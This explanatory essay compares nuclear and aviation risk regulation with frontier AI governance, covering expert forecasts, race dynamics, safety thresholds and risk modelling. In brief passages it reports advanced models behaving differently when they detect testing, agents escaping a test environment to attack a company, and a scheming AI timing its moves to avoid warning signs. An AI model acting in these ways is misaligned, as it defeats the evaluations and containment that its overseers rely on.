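# How to choose under catastrophic uncertainty from advanced AI: safety regulation, decision theory, rivalry and crisis

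## What makes decisions about advanced AI so hard to analyse?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Researchers usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from artificial superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. Companies in the United States and China lead the field, and they and their governments hope for large gains in medicine, science, wealth and military power. Many AI researchers also think the work could end in catastrophe. In this debate, "catastrophe" can refer to different outcomes, such as mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, so an estimate of its likelihood is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome the forecaster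 meant.

Developers and governments have to choose how fast to go while nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is and while competitors are making the same choice. Insurers and safety regulators have long dealt with hazards, and generals and diplomats with opponents. Decisions about advanced AI involve both hazards and opponents, and methods built for one tend to leave out the other.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

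In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They may know this by calculation, as with a fair die, or by counting, as with house fires. An insurer cannot predict whether a particular house will burn this year. But if one house in a thousand burns and rebuilding costs £300,000, the insurer can pay for all the fires by charging every owner £300 plus a share of its expenses, which turns the danger into a fixed cost. In another of Knight's examples, champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and include the loss in the price.

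"Uncertainty", in Knight's sense, begins where a situation is so nearly unique that no such group exists. Someone who opens the first restaurant on a quiet street can put a number on its chances, but has no record of similar restaurants on similar streets to base it on. Knight conceded that in a single case people act on such an estimate much as they would on a real probability. He also thought that a sensible person seldom treats a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes a whole fortune or a life. A gamble with human extinction is the largest possible case of that exception, since there is no other humanity whose better luck could offset the loss.

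According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Choosing a profession at eighteen is a small-scale example. The student does not know what will drive demand for lawyers or nurses in thirty years, cannot put odds on that demand, and cannot be sure what she will want from work at fifty.

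The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, describes a similar scale. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six has known odds and a known bad outcome. With smoking, the bad outcome is known, but each smoker's exact odds are not. With a radically new technology, both the odds and the bad outcome may be unknown. When the odds are unknown, some standard tools stop working. Stefánsson discusses Keeney's definition, which compares two risks with the same expected number of deaths. If *p* is the probability of an accident and *k* the number it would kill, the risk (*p*, *k*) is more catastrophic than (*p*′, *k*′) when *pk* = *p*′*k*′ and *k* is larger than *k*′. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. For AI, as Stefánsson points out, nobody has a precise *p*, so the definition cannot even place AI among the catastrophic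 risks.

### How far apart the experts are

People do state probabilities for AI. The most careful recent forecast of its progress is probably the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts. To count as AGI, a system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, said 2047. Some heads of leading laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario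 Analysis* (2026), a review of the field.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, they saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

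The same researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier, the figures were 5% and 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that individual answers in the earlier survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

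Named specialists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the developer Anthropic, puts the chance within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance to a coin toss, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower estimate of roughly 3% this century, from participants in a forecasting tournament.

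None of these numbers deserves much weight as a measurement. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented among them. Irving spoke in a series of interviews whose organisers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not representative. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% within five years if current practice continues. But the survey defines catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the figure does not directly measure the risk of extinction, and Saeri and colleagues themselves describe such results as summaries of belief. The numbers do show that informed people disagree widely and that the wording of a question can move an answer by decades.

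More polling is unlikely to resolve this, because people disagree about more than the odds. Some researchers expect AI that helps to design its successors to start a self-reinforcing burst of progress. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Besides this factual disagreement, there is one about values, namely how bad it would be for a rival to win compared with everybody losing. The forecasting review finds that the range of timelines has narrowed and moved earlier, but it still advises against waiting for consensus, since the disagreement may last until events settle it.

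### Three decisions

A developer has to decide whether to train or release a more capable model. It can test the model first, but the tests are weaker evidence than an engineer would like. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Two engineers with the same clean test report may therefore draw different conclusions about the next model. Tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

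The developer's choice also depends on its competitors. If it releases the model and has misjudged it, the harm could be irreversible. If it holds back, users lose the model's benefits, and a less careful company may take the lead. People disagree about how far that last risk excuses going ahead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, Irving replied that companies exaggerate how far they depend on one another and could stop on their own, Smartmania reports.

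A government has to decide whether to encourage or restrain its AI developers, but the dispute over how likely the risks are can determine whether officials consider the problem at all. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts put the risk from advanced AI far above that threshold, but an official who doubts them could leave it out in good faith.

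In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose it, it might bring on a war, or humanity might lose control of what the winner builds. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push could create the rival it was meant to beat. But a government that slows its developers and has misread China could face a state with a lead too large to counter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work at the frontier. Their view is evidence about the hazard, but much weaker evidence about China's intentions.

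In the last of the three decisions, two rival governments decide together whether to agree on limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the consequences of a mistake for a proposed treaty under which states would stop any activity that materially advances toward superintelligence. If governments refuse to sign and the warnings are right, the result is human extinction. If they sign and halt, each gives up economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and may fall behind a country that stays out or cheats. Cheating is a serious worry because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

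Even a shared belief in the danger might not prevent a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states mathematically and includes a case in which both expect a race to end in ruin but race anyway, because each fears the other's head start more than ruin.

### A little game theory

Similar traps also turn up in ordinary commerce. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each owner sets a price every morning without knowing the other's. The owners are the *players*, and their *payoffs* are what each gets from every combination of choices. Here, the payoffs are the day's profits in hundreds of pounds, with owner A's figure first.

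| | B keeps the price high | B cuts the price |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the price high | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| A cuts the price | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps the price high, A earns 12 by cutting and 10 by holding. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 3 by holding. Cutting is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 6, although both would have earned 10 if they had held. The pair of price cuts is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither owner can do better by changing course alone, but an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

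If the pumps are slow, an owner who undercuts the other cannot serve all the extra customers and earns 8 instead of 12. With only that number changed, holding is A's best reply if B holds (10 against 8), and cutting is still the best reply if B cuts (6 against 3). There is no longer a dominant strategy, and there are two equilibria, one with high prices and one with low prices.

A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B will hold. Holding brings A 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) on average and cutting brings 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so holding is better only if *p* is above 0.6. An owner who puts the probability at 50% will cut, even though both owners like the high-price outcome best. A's estimate of *p* is an opinion about B, who is also forming an opinion about A. It can't be calculated by counting past cases, so in Knight's terms it is a matter of uncertainty rather than risk. Much of the argument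 about AI races concerns whether the rivals' payoffs resemble the original ones or the altered ones.

### Permitting a hazard, facing an opponent

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft work within what one can call an engineered-risk regime, in which a hazardous technology may operate only after someone has assessed its risk and found it low enough. "Low enough" usually means below an acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk above which the activity may not go ahead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* states that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk above that level, on a broad definition of catastrophe. The approach works best when the parties accept a common way of estimating the risk and some authority can refuse permission.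 Rival states developing AI have no common authority above them. And while a reactor does not become more dangerous because a foreign competitor has switched one on, one state's haste in developing AI can change how much care another takes.

Students of war and crisis ask which move leaves a state best placed, given what its opponent is likely to do next. States often have to make this choice under threat and with little time. A fixed ceiling on risk fits poorly with this approach, because refusing one danger may mean accepting a worse one. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage through AI. Scholars in this tradition take seriously the fear of falling behind, which a safety regulator can usually ignore. They have less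 experience with weapons that may escape their owners' control, and a state that lost control of superintelligence would gain nothing from having reached it first.

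## How do nuclear and aviation regulators decide what is safe enough?

Severe reactor accidents are too rare, and reactors too different from one another, for a regulator to estimate the risk by counting past accidents, as Knight's fire insurer counts fires. But individual parts fail often enough for engineers to have long records of pumps that did not start and valves that stuck. From these records, they can estimate how often a chain of failures will end in a damaged reactor. This technique, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), breaks a nearly unique event into common ones in an attempt to turn what Knight called uncertainty into risk.

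Regulators then compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion, require the operator to reduce the risk further where that is reasonable, and revise the estimate as incident reports come in. Most risk management standards follow roughly this order, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers' safety practices often depart from it.

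### Fault trees and event trees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts begin by naming the outcome they want to prevent, which for a power plant is usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They then list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each will happen.

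To find out how a plant's defences could fail, analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure of a system and branches down to the smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that all the water must pass through. Each pump fails to start once in 20 times, so both fail once in 400 if their failures are unrelated. The valve sticks three times in 400. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, which happens about four times in 400, or once in 100. The tree also shows where to spend money. Improving the valve could prevent more failures than adding a third pump, because the valve causes about three quarters of them.

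An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event and splits at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 100 years on average, two barriers stand between the break and a damaged core, and each barrier fails one time in 100.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Frequency per year if the barriers fail independently | Frequency per year if the second barrier fails 1 time in 10 once the first has failed |
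|---|---|---|
| First barrier works | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| First fails, second works | 0.000099 | 0.00009 |
| Both fail and the core is damaged | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

If the two barriers fail independently, the analyst multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 by 1/100 and gets one damaged core in a million years. But the barriers may share a power cable or a badly trained maintenance crew. If the second fails one time in ten once the first has failed, the estimate becomes one in 100,000 years, or ten times as often.

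Testing each barrier separately might never reveal this link. The first barrier fails so rarely that the second could still fail one time in 100 overall, which is all an engineer would see when testing it alone. The error grows when analysts add up all the sequences that end in the same outcome. With 50 sequences like this one, there would be one damaged core in 20,000 years if the barriers were independent, and one in 2,000 years if they were linked.

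Accidents have often involved linked failures. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. People can also cause linked failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which used to license the country's nuclear sites, gave two examples in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment.

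Analysts have decent figures for slips and lapses, but HSE admitted that it had too few cases of serious misunderstanding to estimate how often one would occur at a particular plant. Without the data for a calculation, it judged that good design could keep such errors and other unquantified factors from raising the chance of a large release of radioactivity by more than a factor of ten.

A basic assessment stops at core damage. Analysts can also estimate how much radioactive material would escape and then how many people it would harm, but each further estimate adds uncertainty. For example, the number of people harmed depends on the wind.

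### Where the limits come from

Under the NRC's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of fatal cancer (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*).

Such effects are hard to calculate, so the NRC also uses simpler stand-ins. One is the frequency of core damage, with a subsidiary goal of no more than one event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 100 reactors would produce about one damaged core a century. The corresponding figure for a large radioactive release before people nearby can take shelter or leave is one per 100,000 years of reactor operation. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argues that a plant meeting these figures would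 do much better than the health goals require.

American reactors must satisfy fixed engineering rules whatever their calculated probabilities, and the core-damage goal is not a pass mark for an individual licence. Designers must show that the plant can survive a prescribed set of accidents under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The plant must also have several layers of protection, from careful construction and emergency cooling to a containment building and evacuation plans, so that safety never depends on just one. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture of fixed guarantees and probability estimates in all five industries they compared, including aviation, finance and submarine operations.

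Airworthiness rules for airliners combine a numerical target with a fixed design requirement. A "catastrophic" failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. US and European guidance on the rule for aircraft systems, known as 25.1309, sets a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure. In addition, no single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

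The limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure comes from rough arithmetic. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. A single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate compliance from the failure rates of components.

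Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limits on risks people already accepted. It set the upper limit for workers at about one death a year per 1,000, the most that large groups in any British industry ordinarily accepted. For members of the public near a large industrial plant, who had not chosen the danger, it set the limit at one in 10,000 a year, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. After a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, partly because designers could achieve it. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally regard a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable.

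Other choices would have been defensible. Risktec thinks one in 1,000 looks lenient for oil and gas installations, where workers typically face a much lower risk. HSE wrote that experts alone should not decide what is tolerable, because other people have to live with the result.

### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people are willing to live with it in return for a benefit, provided that somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. British law requires operators to reduce a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it is already below the upper limit.

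The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the operator has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator would not have to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but would clearly have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

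The two barriers in the event tree illustrate the cases in between. Making them independent would cut the frequency of core damage from ten in a million a year to one in a million. Over 40 years, that reduces the chance of an accident by about 0.00036. If the accident would cost £100 billion, the improvement is worth £36 million on average. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject a modification costing £50 million. An inspector applying the ALARP rule might well insist on it, though the operator could refuse if it cost £5 billion.

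HSE has no formula for deciding when a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it expects operators to spend more relative to the benefit when the original risk is larger. Inspectors usually compare the operator's precautions with established good practice, and turn to detailed calculations mainly for unusual or highly dangerous installations. HSE still uses the gross-disproportion test, although the trade magazine SHP reports that Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment in the later case *Baker*, objected to it.

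In Britain, a plant's operator usually has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The approach developed in British nuclear licensing and the chemical industry, and became much better known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

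Touzet and colleagues point out that someone writing a safety case is trying to support a conclusion, and need not look for every way things could go wrong or estimate how likely each is. A safety case therefore can't replace a risk assessment, and Touzet and colleagues recommend using risk models as part of its evidence.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first full probabilistic assessment of nuclear plants grew out of a political row, recounted in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling might not work properly after a pipe break. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to keep the results from Congress and the public, but they came out. During the controversy, Senator John Pastore asked for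 a numerical assessment of reactor safety, and in 1972 a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work on one.

The Reactor Safety Study came out in 1975, after the newly created NRC had taken over regulation. It used fault trees and event trees to estimate the frequency of core damage, and compared nuclear accidents with more familiar dangers. Designers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but the study surprised engineers by finding that breaks in small pipes could contribute more to the total risk.

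In 1978, a review group called the Lewis Committee praised the study for making the subject more rational and for tracing many accident sequences, but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The data were thin, some of the statistics were poor, and the team could not properly quantify failures with a common cause. The committee also found that the executive summary misrepresented the full report. The NRC told its staff not to use the results uncritically.

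On 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The Reactor Safety Study had already identified this type of accident sequence as a major contributor to core damage. Official inquiries urged the NRC to make more use of the study's technique, probabilistic risk assessment, and in 1988 the agency asked the operators of every plant to look for weaknesses in their own plants.

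The accident was evidence that Rasmussen's team had identified an important route to disaster, but one accident could not show whether the team had correctly estimated how often such accidents would happen.

### Have the estimates been too low?

After Fukushima, critics compared the industry's calculations with the number of accidents that had happened. In a review for the NRC, Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about one damaged core in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, with a median of one in 20,000. Published estimates based on the world's accident record were much higher, between one in 10,000 and one in 500.

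One of those calculations is based on six core-damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, or about one every 2,600 reactor-years. If every reactor had exactly met the American goal of one every 10,000 reactor-years, the expected total would have been one or two accidents.

Siu and colleagues reply that a simple count treats all reactors as interchangeable. It combines Soviet and American designs, ignores improvements made after earlier accidents, and in some versions counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as three independent events. These are good objections to using the world average for a particular American plant, but they are a much weaker defence of the estimates themselves, because an analyst can nearly always find some way in which the last plant to have an accident was different. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts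 to re-examine their models.

The American record cannot show which estimate of core-damage frequency is right. It contains one core-damage accident at a commercial plant of the standard type, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true frequency had been one in 20,000 per reactor-year throughout, the chance of at least one accident would still have been about one in six. From this record, Siu and colleagues calculate that the frequency is probably between one in 100,000 and one in 1,250 per reactor-year, a range that includes most of the rival estimates.

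The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained that plant studies were too optimistic because they looked only at the reactor core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools nearby. It also criticised the NRC for requiring owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. By 2016, the NRC had guidance on what counted as a technically acceptable assessment and had endorsed industry standards and peer review.

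Some of the errors overstated the risk. Early analysts sometimes had to guess how often initiating events would occur, and later statistics showed the guesses were too high. In several studies, the component failure rates that analysts assumed agreed fairly well with operating records. The main weaknesses are in modeling how failures combine and in missing sequences that nobody thought of.

Even so, PRA has repeatedly revealed dangers that engineers had missed. Assessments showed how serious a complete loss of alternating-current power could be, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to withstand one for a set period. French analysts found that in some conditions core damage could be about as likely while a reactor was shut down as at full power, so American analysts began to study shutdowns too. The estimated change in risk from modifying a plant is also more trustworthy than the estimate before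 or after, because many of the uncertainties affect both estimates equally.

Incidents also improve the models. The Reactor Safety Study examined a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama only superficially. As engineers learned more about the fire, they built detailed fire models and used them in later assessments. The NRC also studies events that did not become accidents, estimating how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. It sends a larger inspection team when the estimate is worrying.

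### What the method relies on

All of this depends on operating experience, and aviation has far more of it than nuclear power. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, while the world's reactors together complete only a few hundred reactor-years. In a 1984 review, the NRC reported that data were fairly good for frequent events but poor for rare ones. Failure rates are especially hard to estimate for very reliable equipment because it so rarely fails. The agency estimated that core-melt frequency was uncertain by about a factor of 10 for faults inside the plant, and by a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for external events such as earthquakes.

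Engineers also need to understand how barriers depend on one another. They can look for a shared cable or a flood that would reach two generators, because they have drawings of the plant and know what each part is for. Where they cannot work out the dependence, multiplying the barriers' small failure probabilities will give a reassuringly low figure that may be wrong by a factor of ten or much more.

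These regulators' methods also require that the possible harm be limited. A reactor accident can kill people and leave a region uninhabitable, but analysts can estimate the damage and weigh it against the cost of prevention. Evacuation, the final layer of protection, works only if people have somewhere safe to go. Even though the possible loss was limited, private companies hesitated to build the first commercial reactors until Congress capped their liability in 1957.

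A regulator must also be able to say no. HSE could decide whether to grant or maintain a nuclear licence without interference from the industry or, in normal circumstances, from government departments. The Atomic Energy Commission had been told to promote the technology it regulated, which put it in a much weaker position to refuse.

Refusal also has to leave society reasonably safe. HSE tells its inspectors that the only way to eliminate the risk from an activity is to stop it. If a regulator rejects a proposed reactor, that reactor cannot melt down, and the country gets its electricity from something else. The alternatives are dangerous too, and the NRC's safety goals compare nuclear power with them. But people have long experience of coal and gas plants, so a regulator who refuses a reactor has a fair idea of what will replace it.

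## Can frontier AI be regulated like a nuclear plant?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer a chemist's questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers already use parts of the nuclear regulators' method: they test a new model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards if it has them, and publish some of their reasons for releasing it. But they rarely state what chance of disaster would be too high, so readers of their reports have no figure like "one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years" to compare the results with.

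### From evaluation to release

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular precautions. A model might cross one if it could usefully help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's framework has levels called High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI limited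 the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

So crossing the Critical threshold changed the terms of Astra's release but didn't prevent it. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use thresholds differently. Meta may withhold a model or stop developing it if it crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic use thresholds more as a series of steps, each requiring stronger safeguards.

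Outsiders can follow some of the reasoning in a system card, a document that describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A few developers also write safety cases for particular risks. To argue that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, a developer might describe likely attackers and targets and show that the model fails at the necessary steps. But nobody can test every attack, so the developer tests the model on a sample of hacking exercises. Touzet and colleagues warn that when a safety case replaces an untestable claim with a related testable one, it gives a poor account of how things could go wrong. A safety case for a training run is even harder to write, because the model does not exist yet and the developer has to argue from earlier models.

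Independent evaluators could check these claims, but they often depend on the company they are checking. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Evaluators who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks. Giving them access to its inner workings would help, but would also make the model easier to steal.

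Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also model how serious harms could come about, use independent assessors under specified conditions, explain why they are releasing a model, and monitor it afterwards. They must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. But the code does not require a numerical estimate of risk, so a company can describe a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely but high in impact.

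### What the thresholds leave out

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on who is trying to misuse the model and how good the defences are. Judging risk by capability alone is a little like regulating aircraft by engine power without considering the crash rate. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that precautions based on capability alone are hard to justify or adjust, because developers have not tied them to a specific way people could be harmed.

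They also find no shared standard for how much risk is acceptable. Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and often leave out the safety margins that the European code requires.

Many developers estimate "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. Suppose a company releases any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times its starting level, even though every model passed. If competitors also use one another's models as baselines, risk can rise across the whole industry in the same way.

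AI safety frameworks usually treat each danger separately. A model may be just inside the limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation without anyone having to decide whether the total risk is acceptable. Adding up the risks would be difficult because a power cut and a loss of public trust have no obvious common scale.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI proposed a more systematic approach that treats a capability score as only one input to a risk estimate (Touzet et al., 2025). Under this approach, analysts should first use fault trees and event trees to write out the chain of events from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

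One of their examples begins with the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away passwords or other access. Criminals may adapt the model, existing defences may miss the resulting attack, and the attack may then cause a power cut. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals adapt the model, and that they are equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. The other figures, shown below, are also invented.

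| | Skilled attackers | Unskilled attackers | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences miss the attack | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| An attack that gets through causes a power cut | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both happen | 6.3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The chance that an attacker gets past the defences and causes damage is 3.2%. This is higher than the 2% obtained by multiplying the two averages, 20% and 10%, because attackers who are good at getting past the defences are also good at causing damage. With the 50% chance that criminals adapt the model, the risk of a power cut is 1.6%, rather than the 1% obtained from the averages. Touzet and colleagues recommend keeping track of such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one event changes the probability of another.

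Investigators can also use the networks to update an estimate. If they learn that an attack got past the defences, the probability that the attackers were skilled rises from 50% to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88%.

Most of the inputs have to come from expert judgement because there are few past cases to count. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. He then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. Analysts can enter such answers as ranges and use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges. This produces a spread of possible results, which shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but the spread will still be wrong if the experts' ranges are wrong.

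Under one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues outline, developers would express these estimates in deaths or economic damage, and independent experts would audit them. A regulator would then compare the estimates with a limit set in advance and decide whether the developer could release the model.

### Insuring against invented disasters

A risk model can only include events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way of identifying more of them. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who look only at the first group tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could occur.

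The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind from the south-west. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story. Underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for real disasters, publish the story and the new total, and begin another round.

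The calculation multiplies the frequency of each kind of event by its average loss. Suppose AI accidents costing £50 million each happen twice a year, for an expected loss of £100 million a year. The underwriters then consider a hypothetical disaster that would cost £100 billion, which they expect once in 200 years. This adds £500 million a year, bringing the total to £600 million. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of that disaster unaided would estimate £200 million a year on average, which is £400 million too low.

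The average does not show how uneven the losses would be. In most years the big disaster would not happen, but in the year it did, the losses would be more than 150 times the average. Carpenter and colleagues therefore also estimate the variance of the losses, which measures how widely they are spread.

They keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that a writer's enthusiasm for a frightening story does not inflate the estimate of its probability. The separation could also correct exaggerated fears, if the underwriters do not share them. A detailed story may be useful whatever its probability, because it can show where somebody could have prevented the disaster.

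Underwriters can't check their loss estimates against an event that never happens. In their basic treatment of this problem, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. But underwriters who all learned from hurricanes and car bombs may make the same mistakes about AI. They also model disasters as losses that recur at a steady average rate, whereas human extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to compensate. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a steady rate might suit a scheming AI model, which would avoid giving warning signs. But such a model might also wait for a good opportunity, which would concentrate the danger in particular periods. The method seems better suited to expensive but survivable disasters, such as a long power cut, than to extinction.

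### Do the engineers' assumptions hold?

AI developers, like nuclear engineers, have plenty of ordinary faults to study, because so many people use their models. But most of the data on use and harm come from voluntary disclosure. There is no record of a complete loss of human control, and one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to those of a more capable successor.

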